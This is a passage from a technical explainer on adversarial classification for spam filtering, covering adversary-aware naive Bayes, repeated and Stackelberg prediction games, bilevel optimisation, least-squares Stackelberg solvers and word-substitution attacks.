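| Synonyms | Naive Bayes | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
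| Synonyms | Aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

With added words, all 481 spams got past naive Bayes. At a penalty of 10, the aware filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed before any attack. The two counts are also close at the other penalties and in the "add length" scenario. This is probably because naive Bayes already accepted 94 of the spams, so the spammer had no reason to change them and the correction had little effect on them. The aware filter seems to have missed these unchanged spams but caught essentially all the spam that the spammer disguised.

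Replacing words with synonyms gave the spammer fewer options, and naive Bayes still caught 73 spams at a penalty of 10. The aware filter also recovered less. It missed 164 spams, while naive Bayes missed 94 on untouched mail. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain why the recovery was smaller.

The main measure for comparing the filters is average utility per message, which has a maximum of 1 and can be calculated from the counts. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes scores 0.93 on untouched mail and 0.66 against added words, while the aware filter scores 0.94 against the same attack. Accepting every message would score 0.67, so naive Bayes is slightly worse than no filter under this attack.

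At a penalty of 1,000 the same three scores are 0.54, 0.32 and 0.89. The aware filter's lead under attack is much larger here, but about three fifths of it comes from a single false positive, which lowers naive Bayes's average utility by 0.35; the aware filter had no false positives. The number of missed spams is therefore a better guide to what the method achieved than the utilities at high penalties.

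On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam, and its accuracy on legitimate mail was quite high. Dalvi and colleagues then trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data to imitate ordinary drift. They left out the overall share of spam, which differs between the collections, and the results were only marginally worse than with training on Email-Data.

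Speed wasn't a problem. The filter needed less than 5 milliseconds per message in every scenario. The spammer needed about 500 milliseconds in "add length", where a greedy search is not enough, and much less in the other two scenarios.

### Why an attack can lower false positives

The aware filter made fewer false positives under attack than naive Bayes made on untouched mail, because the spammer seldom sends a message that looks like spam. Suppose a message arrives that the ordinary filter would block, but that a few extra words would have got through. In the model, a spammer would always have added those words, so their absence is conclusive evidence that the sender wasn't a spammer. Both parts of P_A(x′ | spam) are zero, and the aware filter accepts the message. This lets through a legitimate conference announcement that reads like an advertisement.

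On Ling-Spam this rescued at most two messages, too few to establish much. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) give better evidence in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. They use the same correction, but weight each possible original by the probability that the spammer would turn it into x′, which the 2004 formula sets to either zero or one. They attacked three collections by adding up to two words to each spam message. Their filter had a lower false positive rate than naive Bayes on Enron-Spam (13.2% against 28.3%) and Spambase (3.7% against 6.6%). On Ling-Spam the rates were almost the same (3.9% against 4.0%), although the share of missed spam fell from 100% to 5.7%. The correction therefore seems to reduce false positives, but by an amount that depends a good deal on the mail.

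The inference that helps legitimate senders would equally help a spammer who didn't disguise its mail. Before any attack, naive Bayes at a penalty of 10 caught 387 of the 481 Ling-Spam spams, and the "add words" spammer found a disguise worth using for all 387. By the formula, the aware filter gives each of these messages, in its original form, zero probability of being spam, so at least 387 spams would have got through if the spammer had sent its mail unaltered.

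Dalvi and colleagues did not report a test of this kind. In their experiments, the spammer who altered the test mail had exactly the costs, the payoff of 20 and the complete knowledge of naive Bayes that the filter assumed. Lowd and Meek considered such complete knowledge unrealistic. The 2004 error counts show how well the filter reverses a disguise when it knows how the spammer chose it, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform against other spammers.

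Naveiro and colleagues did test attackers who departed from the assumptions. On Spambase, with at most one added word, they varied the attacker's beliefs about how likely the filter was to block each message. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treated these beliefs as known. The two filters did about equally well when the attacker's beliefs were close to the assumed ones. As they moved further away, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, while theirs mostly kept it and stayed above 87%. But when the attacker behaved exactly as expected, allowing for a lot of uncertainty made their filter worse.

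### One step of anticipation is not an equilibrium

The abstract of the 2004 paper describes its classifier as "optimal given the adversary's optimal strategy", but that strategy is optimal only against the ordinary filter, which the learner has since replaced. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, identify this as the simplification in the 2004 approach. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, say that each player in the 2004 game can adapt only once.

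*Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) defines both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria in terms of best responses. With the learner as leader, both require the spammer's move to be a best response to the filter the learner actually uses. The aware filter is a best response to the disguised mail, but the reverse is not true, so the pair is neither kind of equilibrium.

In the two-word example with the aware filter, a spammer whose pitch contains neither word should send it unchanged. The pitch gets through, and the spammer earns the full 20 instead of the 18 it would have earned by adding two words to fool the ordinary filter.

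A learner that had to commit first would do best to block all four versions of the pitch rather than use either filter. If it accepted any version, the spammer could start from the most common one, which contains neither word, and either send it unchanged or turn it into an accepted version. In the example, the pitch is about 100 times as likely to come from a spammer as from a legitimate sender, so blocking every version is worth the occasional false positive, even with a penalty of 10.

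That commitment is a Stackelberg solution for this one pitch, but it isn't part of a Nash equilibrium. Once no version gets through, the spammer stops adding extra words. Hardly any spam then contains both "meeting" and "agenda", so the learner would do better to accept messages that do. As soon as it accepts them, the spammer adds the words again, so no pair of fixed moves is stable. Dritsoula and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their game, where the defender must choose its classifier at random in equilibrium.

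Planning one step ahead still has some value, because a spammer may take days to notice that a filter has changed and will keep responding to the old one until then. The aware filter makes sense during that period, but the learner gets no warning of when the period ends. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) includes a model with a similar delay, in which people respond to a blend of earlier classifiers, with older ones counting for less. At one extreme, they respond only to the most recent earlier classifier, much as the 2004 spammer does.

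### The repeated game

Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep playing. This raises a difficulty for the spammer, because FindMCC works on naive Bayes and the aware filter is no longer a naive Bayes filter. They assumed that the spammer gets round this by training a naive Bayes copy on the labels that the real filter gives to its mail. A round then goes like this:

1. The spammer takes the original test messages and disguises the spam against its current copy.
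2. The learner classifies the result with an aware filter built on that same copy.
3. The spammer trains a new copy on these messages and the labels they received.

The copies performed about as well as the real filters, which Dalvi and colleagues took as support for the shortcut. The support is only partial because two filters can have similar error rates and still accept different messages. The learner also has access to the spammer's copy in every round, so the attacker again matches the learner's assumptions exactly.

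When this game was played on Ling-Spam with added words, the aware filter did significantly better than the naive Bayes copy in every round, by the widest margin at a penalty of 1,000. The players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values for as long as the game ran.

Dalvi and colleagues traced the cause to the "good" words, those with the most negative scores. Suppose "meeting" is one of them in the first round. The spammer adds it to its messages, so the next copy learns that "meeting" is common in spam and stops giving it a helpful score. In the second round the spammer switches from "meeting" to other words, such as "agenda". Now "meeting" is rare in spam again, so the copy after that gives it a helpful score again, and the spammer goes back to it in the third round. (The paper says the word's log odds become high here, but the argument requires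 them to be low.) Since the spammer can only add words in this scenario, its whole strategy is to choose good ones, and the utility follows the same two-round cycle as the scores.

Half of this cycle also appears in Lowd and Meek's Hotmail data, where overused dictionary words had begun to count against a message. Whether spammers would later return to abandoned words depends on how long filters retain data on them. In the 2004 experiment, each copy of the filter was trained only on the latest round.

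Discarding past data can cause endless cycles in other settings too. In *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024), users choose between several services, and each service retrains its classifier on the users it attracts. In an example with five users and two classifiers, services that keep no past data oscillate forever. If they keep some, they are guaranteed to converge to a state with no errors. This guarantee depends on users changing services without altering their data, so it doesn't carry over to spam. Still, it suggests that pooling the mail from several rounds would have been worth trying.

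Dalvi and colleagues left open the question of how best to play over many rounds, when a player might accept a loss now to gain more later. Brückner doubts that spammers plan this way, because they typically rent networks of hijacked computers and want each campaign to make a profit. He therefore treats the contest as a series of separate games, in which each side uses what it learned from earlier rounds but minimises only its current costs. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) also treats the rounds as separate games when the learner can add each observed attack to its training data and update the filter. The players in the 2004 experiment also took one round at a time, but the spammer always responded to the previous filter. In the later prediction games, the learner looks for an equilibrium within the round.

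## Filters that commit first: the Stackelberg prediction game

The 2004 filter is the best reply to a spammer who is still responding to an older filter. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, looked for the filter that does best once the spammer has seen it and responded. They kept the linear classifier but let the spammer shift each feature of a message by any amount, instead of adding or swapping whole words. Larger shifts carry a larger penalty. Setting a derivative to zero then gives the spammer's best response, without a search through combinations of words.

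### Two cost functions

Let xᵢ be the list of feature values of the i-th training message, and yᵢ its true class, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter's weights, one per feature, form the list w, and it blocks a message if the weighted sum of the features, the score w·xᵢ, is positive. The learner chooses w, and the other player replaces each xᵢ with an altered version xᵢ′. Each player tries to make its own cost as small as possible:

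learner: Σ aᵢ · ℓ₋₁(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ₋₁ / 2) · ‖w‖²

data generator: Σ bᵢ · ℓ₊₁(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ₊₁ / 2n) · Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The sums run over the n training messages. The functions ℓ₋₁ and ℓ₊₁ are *losses*, each of which turns a message's score into a penalty for one player. The learner's loss could be the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − yᵢ · score), which is zero only if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ set how much each message matters to each player, and each set of weights adds up to 1. A provider might give legitimate business mail a large aᵢ, for example.

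The second term in each cost is a penalty, and the *regularisation parameters* ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ set its strength. The learner's penalty is the squared length of w, ‖w‖², which discourages large weights that fit accidents of the training sample. The data generator's penalty, the transformation cost, is the average squared distance between the original and altered messages, so moving a message twice as far quadruples its contribution. This is cruder than the 2004 model, which could assign a different cost to every change. Here a change to "Viagra" adds the same penalty as an equal change to "the", regardless of the effect on sales.

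Both players care about future mail, which neither of them has. Brückner and Scheffer therefore use the old messages as a stand-in and ask how those messages would look if their senders had adapted to the filter, without trying to predict particular emails.

### All senders as one player

The *data generator* stands for everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders. Brückner justifies this by saying that senders don't compete with each other. They all want their mail delivered, and spammers and legitimate senders both lose something when the filter blocks their messages.

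While the filter stays fixed, messages don't affect each other, as in the 2004 game, so a thousand separate senders with these costs would respond exactly as the single player does. Spammers do interfere with each other when the learner retrains, because a padding word stops working if too many of them have used it.

Including legitimate senders matters more. In the 2004 game their mail never changed, but here they may also rewrite it to get past the filter. Brückner and Scheffer say that in reality few of them do, except perhaps the senders of newsletters. Their general formulation allows a transformation cost that forbids changes to legitimate mail, but the squared distance treats both classes alike. Legitimate senders can instead be given a very small weight bᵢ, which leaves them little reason to change anything. Brückner and Scheffer had no information about individual costs, so they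 made all the weights equal in their experiments.

### Why not assume the worst?

Many earlier robust classifiers assumed an attacker who only wants to do damage. In some of these models the attacker deletes the features whose loss hurts the filter most, and in others it moves each message to the worst point in a box around its original position. The learner responds by choosing the filter whose worst case is least bad. This *minimax* strategy is the right one in a zero-sum game.

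Brückner and Scheffer argue that it is often too pessimistic to assume that the spammer and the filter have exactly opposite goals, because a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch most spam with almost no false positives. They had already made this point in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), where both sides move simultaneously.

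In the small game of strict and tolerant filters, a minimax learner picks the strict filter to guard against disguised mail. But the spammer would have no reason to send disguised mail to a tolerant filter, so the learner gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) puts the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, and the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at around $200 million. This ratio of about 100 to 1 also suggests that spam is far from zero-sum, but doesn't prove it. If every dollar a spammer earned cost its victims exactly 100 dollars, the two sides would still rank all outcomes in opposite orders, and minimax would still be the right strategy. The stronger argument comes from the 2004 game, where blocked job offers and the cost of disguise each hurt one side without helping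 the other.

The minimax filter's one advantage is that its guarantee holds whatever the spammer does. Brückner and Scheffer recommend their own solution only when the learner can expect the data generator to minimise its costs.

### Why the filter moves first

Brückner and Scheffer have the learner move first because a spammer can probe the filter. They argue that a learner may then be ill-advised to play a Nash equilibrium. Doing so is safe only if the spammer knows nothing about the chosen filter, the equilibrium is unique and the spammer also plays its equilibrium strategy.

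However, the model assumes that the data generator knows the exact value of w, which goes further than probing. Brückner and colleagues later called this "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", since email providers don't publish full documentation of their defences. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) say that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge, except perhaps insiders. They still see some use for the assumption when the filter comes first and the attacker has time to study it.

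The learner needs more information than the data generator, because it must predict the response to every filter it might choose. That requires knowing the data generator's loss, its weights and ρ₊₁, whereas the data generator needs only w and its own objective to respond. Rios Insua and colleagues doubt that such knowledge is realistic in security, where adversaries try to conceal information. Brückner and Scheffer did not measure spammers' losses either. They chose ρ₊₁ by cross-validation on old mail, so its value reflects which setting worked well more than how much a spammer loses by disguising a message.

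### A problem inside a problem

Let R(w) be the set of best responses to the filter w, meaning all the altered samples that give the data generator its lowest possible cost. The learner's problem is then

minimise over w: the largest value of the learner's cost over all responses in R(w)

This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem with another player's optimisation problem as a constraint. For each w it considers, the learner has to work out what the data generator would do.

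The words "largest value" account for ties among the spammer's best responses. Suppose that in the small game a spammer facing the tolerant filter earned 2 from either plain or disguised mail. The learner would get 3 from plain mail and 1 from disguised mail. An *optimistic* learner expects 3 and chooses the tolerant filter. A *pessimistic* learner expects 1 and chooses the strict filter, which gives it 2. Brückner and Scheffer take the pessimistic view. It is milder than minimax because the learner considers the worst of the spammer's best responses, not the worst of all its possible moves.

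The pessimistic version is harder to solve. Cao, Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation*, point out that it has something like three levels. The data generator minimises its cost, the tie-break selects the minimiser that maximises the learner's cost, and the learner minimises that maximum.

Even optimistic bilevel problems with linear objectives and constraints are NP-hard, a 1985 result that Brückner and Scheffer cite. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, proved that deciding whether the leader can reach a given target remains NP-complete even when the leader chooses only one number between 0 and 1. In their proof, the follower's problem extracts the base-3 digits of that number, so one number can encode a list of yes-or-no choices.

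Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) showed in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that the leader's cost, as a function of its own move, can have sudden jumps even if both players' cost functions are smooth. But if the follower's cost is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, the follower has a single best response, which changes smoothly with the leader's move.

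Brückner and Scheffer attribute most of the difficulty of their problem to limits on what a message can be. For example, a feature that counts how often a word occurs can't fall below zero. As the learner raises that word's weight, the sender uses the word less, until the count reaches zero. The sender's response has a kink at that point, so it has no derivative there. General methods for such problems existed, but Brückner and Scheffer say these methods worked only for small problems and did not always converge, even to a local optimum.

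### How the two levels become one

Their Theorem 1 removes the limits. It assumes that the feature space is unrestricted, so every list of numbers is the feature list of some message. It also assumes that the data generator's loss ℓ₊₁ is convex in the score (it never curves downwards) and has a continuous derivative.

For a fixed filter, the data generator minimises, separately for each message i,

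bᵢ · ℓ₊₁(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ₊₁ / 2n) · ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

The first term is convex and the second is a bowl centred on the original message, so their sum has exactly one minimum. At the minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ℓ₊₁′ for the slope of the loss at the new score, this means

bᵢ · ℓ₊₁′ · w + (ρ₊₁ / n) · (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0

and therefore

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢ w, where τᵢ = −(n bᵢ / ρ₊₁) · ℓ₊₁′

The sender moves every message along the weight vector w, and τᵢ gives the distance and direction, because moving at right angles to w would add to the penalty without changing the score. If the loss rises with the score, τᵢ is negative, so the sender reduces features with positive weights and increases those with negative weights, in proportion to the weights. Lowd and Meek's attacker, whose penalty grew in proportion to each change, altered only the feature that changed the score most per unit of penalty. With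 a squared penalty, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the sender spreads its changes over all the features that the filter uses.

The new score is w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². Putting this into the learner's cost gives a problem with a single level:

minimise over w and all τᵢ: Σ aᵢ · ℓ₋₁(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ₋₁ / 2) · ‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ = −(n bᵢ / ρ₊₁) · ℓ₊₁′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) for every message

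One of Brückner and Scheffer's email collections had 541,713 features, and they trained each filter on 400 messages. Describing every possible change to those messages would take about 217 million numbers, but now 400 values of τᵢ are enough.

Ties also stop mattering. The sender may be indifferent between several emails with the same feature list, but the filter uses only the features, so it gives them all the same score. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, note that this removes the pessimism from the problem, since the learner no longer has a worst response to guard against.

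The assumption about the feature space is strong, because an email either contains a word or doesn't, with no values in between. Brückner and Scheffer trained their filters on continuous features, which they built from the words with kernel principal component analysis. Because each word is still either present or absent, emails can't occupy every point in that space, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

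### One best response, but perhaps many candidate filters

The theorem guarantees that the data generator has a unique best response, in feature space, to each filter. It doesn't guarantee that the best filter is unique or that an algorithm will find it. The single-level problem is generally not convex, so it can have several local minima with different objective values.

Brückner observes that all Stackelberg equilibria of a game give the leader the same objective value, so if there are several, the learner can pick any of them. It doesn't have to coordinate with the spammer, as it might in a game with several Nash equilibria.

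Brückner and Scheffer use *sequential quadratic programming*, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler quadratic one near the current point and solves that. They show that if the losses are smooth enough, this method can find a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum. Such a point may be the best filter in its neighbourhood but still be worse than one further away. Later work has found global solutions for a version with squared errors, most recently *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

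### Worst-case loss

Brückner and Scheffer worked out the game for three data generators. The first has the loss ℓ₊₁ = −ℓ₋₁ and the same weights as the learner, so it gains whatever the learner loses through misclassified mail. Brückner notes that even this game is zero-sum only if ρ₋₁ and ρ₊₁ are both zero, because each player's penalty counts only against that player.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case. If the learner's loss curves upwards, its negative curves downwards, and only a straight line avoids the conflict. However, the bilevel problem simplifies for a different reason, which is that both players are now looking at the same loss. Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty on changes with a limit on how far each message can move. The learner then trains on the worst version of each message within that distance. (The paper and Brückner's thesis both misprint the condition for this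 limit, but the thesis also describes it in words, as a sphere around the original message.)

With the hinge loss, this is a form of the *support vector machine for invariances*. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose weights w minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖². The version for invariances computes the hinge loss on the worst permitted variant of each training example. It matches the game only for one filter at a time, because senders under a penalty move further when the weights are larger, whereas the SVM for invariances fixes the limit on how far examples can move.

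This data generator is a strange model of legitimate senders because it raises the scores of legitimate messages to increase the learner's loss. Under this model, someone sending a job offer would accept a penalty to make it look more like spam.

### Linear loss

The second data generator simply wants low scores. Its loss is the score itself, whatever the true class, so the slope ℓ₊₁′ is always 1 and τᵢ = −n bᵢ / ρ₊₁. With equal weights, bᵢ is 1/n and τᵢ is −1/ρ₊₁ for every message. Each score then falls by

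‖w‖² / ρ₊₁

Suppose w has length 2 and ρ₊₁ is 8. Every score then falls by 2²/8 = 0.5. For example, w has length 2 if the word "free" has weight 1.6 and "meeting" has weight −1.2. A message that contains only "free" has features (1, 0) and a score of 1.6. Its sender subtracts 1/8 of each weight from the matching feature, which gives (0.8, 0.15) and a score of 1.28 − 0.18 = 1.1. Leaving out the common factor 1/n, the lower score reduces the data generator's cost by 0.5, and changing the message adds 0.25.

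In an ordinary linear filter with its threshold at zero, doubling every weight doubles every score and changes no decisions. In the game, it also doubles what a sender gains from each small change, so senders move their messages twice as far and the messages' scores fall four times as much. A spam that scores 0.8 when w has length 2 scores 0.3 after the sender's response, and the filter still blocks it. If the learner doubles the weights, the message starts at 1.6, falls by 2 and gets through with a score of −0.4. This message's score after the response is highest when w has length 1.6 and is negative when the length exceeds 3.2. A learner who wants to catch spam near the boundary therefore has a reason to keep its weights small, apart from its own penalty ρ₋₁.

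If the learner uses the hinge loss, it can compensate for the fall by requiring a larger margin for spam than for legitimate mail during training. If the fall is κ, a spam message has zero loss when its original score is at least 1 + κ, and a legitimate message when its score is at most −(1 − κ). With κ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and −0.5. These are the constraints of an existing method, the *SVM with uneven margins*. As ρ₊₁ grows, changes stop being worthwhile, κ shrinks to zero, and the method becomes an ordinary SVM.

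In this version of the game, the margins are uneven because all the scores fall, which moves spam closer to the boundary and legitimate mail further from it. Brückner and Scheffer find the uneven margins intuitive for a different reason, that spam varies a lot while legitimate mail hardly changes, but in this version legitimate mail changes just as much as spam.

They also call the difference between the two methods merely syntactic, since κ is a fixed setting in the SVM and follows from ‖w‖² in the game. But the difference can change which weight the learner chooses. Suppose there are nine legitimate messages and one spam, and their only feature is 0 in all ten. An SVM sets w to 0, whatever its margins, because no weight can tell the messages apart. In the game with ρ₊₁ = 8 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1, the learner's objective falls from 1 at w = 0 to 0.6 when w is about 2.83 or −2.83. Either of these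 large weights leads all ten senders to lower their scores to −1, which is the score the learner wants for the nine legitimate messages.

If the spam's feature in the same example is 0.1 instead of 0, the learner's loss is about 0.57 at the positive weight and about 0.63 at the negative one. A solver that starts at −1 and only takes steps that reduce the loss will end at the negative weight and miss the better filter.

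### Logistic loss

A sender with linear loss keeps working on a message that is already sure to get through. The third data generator uses the loss log(1 + e^score), which is close to zero for very low scores and grows almost linearly for high ones. Its slope is 1 / (1 + e^−score), so the sender makes nearly the full effort for a message that the filter would confidently block and hardly any for one that it would confidently let through. This loss suits both kinds of sender, since both lose something when the filter blocks their mail.

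The table compares the three data generators when w has length 2, ρ₊₁ is 8 and all weights are equal. In the worst-case row, the learner uses the hinge loss, and the data generator incurs a penalty for changes instead of having a fixed limit on them.

| Data generator's loss | Spam with score 1 moves to | Legitimate message with score −1 moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear | 0.50 | −1.50 |
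| Logistic | 0.67 | −1.12 |

With logistic loss, the spam's score falls by 0.33 and the legitimate message's by only 0.12. The difference grows for messages further from the boundary, so legitimate mail that already looks harmless barely changes. The model produces this difference without giving the data generator the messages' labels.

The price is that τᵢ no longer has a simple formula. The slope depends on the score after the change, which itself depends on τᵢ, so the solver has to satisfy

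τᵢ · (1 + e^−(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)) + n bᵢ / ρ₊₁ = 0

for every message while it searches for w. For any given w, each equation has exactly one solution, which a computer can find quickly. Brückner and Scheffer solved the whole problem with Ipopt, a general-purpose program for nonlinear optimisation. Of their three versions, this one did best overall in their tests on real email, although the linear version was much faster to train.

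## Exact solutions, discrete words and tied responses

The solver that Brückner and Scheffer used in 2011 could stop at a filter that was better than similar filters but not the best overall. Later researchers found that they could compute the best filter if both players measured success by squared error. Others worked on the harder problem without that restriction and dropped assumptions that fit email badly, such as features that can take any value and an attacker with a single best response. This work models attackers more realistically, but its algorithms have weaker guarantees than the squared-error methods.

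### The game with squared errors

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding introduced this version in 2020. The learner predicts a number, w·x, which should be close to the true label y. The attacker wants the prediction to be close to a target z instead. For example, a wine producer may want the model to rate a mediocre wine 8 out of 10. Once the attacker has seen w, it changes x to the x′ that minimises

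(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²

Here γ sets the penalty for changes, as ρ₊₁ did in 2011. The conditions of the 2011 theorem hold, so the attacker has one best response, which moves x along the weight vector w. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the distance from the target, and this makes the response easy to work out by hand. Setting the gradient to zero and dividing by 2 gives

(w·x′ − z) w + γ(x′ − x) = 0

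Let s be the prediction after the change, w·x′. Then x′ = x − (s − z)w/γ. Multiplying both sides by w gives

s = w·x − α(s − z), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

and therefore

s = (w·x + αz) / (1 + α)

The new prediction is a weighted average of the old prediction and the attacker's target. The target's share is α/(1 + α), which grows with the learner's weights and shrinks as the penalty for changes rises. When α is 1, the attacker moves the prediction exactly halfway to its target. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) derive the same formula using a matrix identity in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*.

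The learner can now put this response into its own squared error and minimise

Σ [ (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ) / (1 + α) − yᵢ ]²

The attacker's problem has disappeared, but what remains is still awkward, because α depends on w and appears in the denominator.

### An example with one feature

Suppose γ is 1 and the only example has x = 2, true label 1 and attacker's target 0. A learner unaware of the attacker picks w = 0.5, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. Then α is 0.25, the attacker lowers x from 2 to 1.6, and the prediction drops to 0.8.

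A learner that anticipates the response chooses w so that 2w/(1 + w²) = 1, and the only solution is w = 1. This weight would predict 2 on the original data, but the attacker lowers x to 1, so the prediction is 1. With a larger weight, the attacker responds so strongly that the prediction falls below 1. At w = 2 it is 0.8 again.

The pair w = 1 and x′ = 1 is also a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker is already playing its best response and the learner has zero loss. The two solutions coincide only because the learner can reach zero loss. If the true label were 1.2, no weight would get the prediction above 1 after the attacker's response, so a learner that commits first would still choose w = 1 and accept a loss of 0.04. But if x′ stayed at 1, the learner would prefer w = 1.2. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because the learner can fit 1.2 exactly to any fixed x′ that the attacker would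 choose, but the attacker would then change x′.

A learner that simply retrained after each attack would raise its weight from 0.6 to 0.82, 1.00, 1.20, 1.46 and so on without limit. Its predictions would climb to about 1 and then fall towards the attacker's target. A penalty on large weights could stop this, but the squared-error game, unlike the 2011 game, doesn't include one.

### Least squares on a sphere

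Bishop and colleagues found the best filter by bisection. They guessed a value for the lowest possible loss, checked whether any filter could beat it, and halved the range of candidate values each time. Every check required solving a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Each run took about 30 of these programs in experiments by Wang and colleagues, who reduced the search to a single program by making the guessed value one of the unknowns. They then simplified that program to a *second-order cone program*, a convex problem that is much faster to solve. Both of their methods find a global optimum. In theory, bisection does too if each program is solved exactly, but no real solver does this.

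Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, found a simpler form. They replaced w and α with

v = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and h = (α − 1) / (α + 1)

Since ‖w‖² = γα, the squared lengths add up to

‖v‖² + h² = [ 4α + (α − 1)² ] / (α + 1)² = 1

so v and h together are a point on a sphere of radius 1. The prediction after the attacker's response becomes

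s = (√γ/2) v·x + (1 + h)z/2

This has no denominator and is linear in v and h, so the learner solves an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere.

The change of variables is a stereographic projection, which mapmakers use to relate a flat map to a globe. A filter with all its weights at zero sits at the south pole, and filters with larger weights lie further north. The north pole represents infinite weights, against which the attacker would get exactly its target. Wang and colleagues prove that if the game has a best filter with finite weights, some best point on the sphere lies away from the north pole. The formula w = √γ v/(1 − h) converts that point back into a filter. In the example with a true label of 1, the sphere is a circle and the loss on it is (v − 1)². The loss is smallest at v = 1, h = 0, which converts back to w = 1.

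Minimising a quadratic function on a sphere is closely related to the *trust-region subproblem*, a standard problem with good global methods. Adapting these methods lets the learner get within any chosen distance ε of the lowest loss, even though a sphere is not a convex set and a search could in principle get stuck at a worse solution. The computation grows roughly in proportion to N/√ε, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the data. This would suit text, since each email contains few of the words in the vocabulary.

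The table gives some reported run times in seconds, all on synthetic data. The first column of times comes from the 2021 experiments. The others come from *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, which used a newer computer and data with about one nonzero entry in 10,000.

| Method | 1,000 examples, 2,000 features | 15,000 examples, 30,000 features | 90,000 examples, 30,000 features |
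|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection (2020) | 7,496 | – | – |
| Single semidefinite program (2021) | 178 | – | – |
| Cone program (2021) | 0.8 | 342 | 490 |
| Sphere, earlier solver | – | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Sphere, 2026 solver | – | 0.7 | 9.0 |

The speed-up of more than 20,000 times claimed in the 2021 paper excludes the time needed to decompose a matrix before the cone program can start. Including that time, as the table does, reduces the factor to a little under 10,000, which still cuts two hours to less than a second. The sphere methods avoid this decomposition, which takes up most of the cone program's time on the larger problems.

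The 2026 solver keeps two copies of the solution. It fits one copy to the data by solving a linear system, rescales the other to length 1, and repeats until the two match. The proof shows that any point the solver converges to is *stationary*, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. Stationarity doesn't guarantee a global optimum, although the paper argues that every such point is one. In the one-feature example, the point v = −1 is also stationary but has the highest loss on the circle. The evidence for global optimality is therefore mostly empirical. On the wine, building and insurance data, the solver's loss was within 0.01% of the cone program's.

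None of these tests used spam. On 1,599 red wines, with simulated producers who wanted every wine rated at least 6 or at least 8, the 2021 methods and bisection had the lowest prediction errors, below those of ordinary ridge regression and the 2011 solver. Squared error suits ratings, but it is an odd choice for spam because it penalizes scores that overshoot the target. A spammer whose target is −1 would accept a penalty for changing a message in order to raise its score from −3 towards −1. The learner would likewise count a score of 3 as an error for a spam with label 1. The learner also needs to know the attacker's target for every training example.

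### Words that can replace each other

The closed-form response relies on shifting every feature by a fraction. A spammer can't do this with words, but it can swap one word for another. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) builds a game around such swaps. Each spammer has an ideal message, which it would send if there were no filter, and looks for the lowest-cost variant that gets through. It can send only a limited number of test messages, and if the best variant it finds is over its cost budget, it sends the ideal message anyway.

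Under the simple cost functions of most earlier models, replacing one word with another counts as two changes. Li and Vorobeychik put words into groups of substitutes, such as synonyms or misspellings ("claerance" for "clearance"). Their cost function uses the closest match within each group, and by their formula a swap from "money" to "cash" has zero cost. In simulated attacks on Enron email, allowing substitution greatly reduced the cost of evasion, and larger groups reduced it further. A learner that assumes the simple cost will therefore rule out some disguises that the spammer can easily use.

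Spammers can replace a word that raises a message's score with one the filter has no weight for, which is a reason to keep words that add little accuracy. Designers often drop such words because a model with fewer features is less likely to overfit the training data. Suppose "money" has a weight of 2 and "cash" would have had a weight of 1.5, but the learner dropped "cash" because "money" already caught most of the same spam. A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" lowers the message's score by 2. If the filter had kept both words, the swap would have lowered the score by only 0.5.

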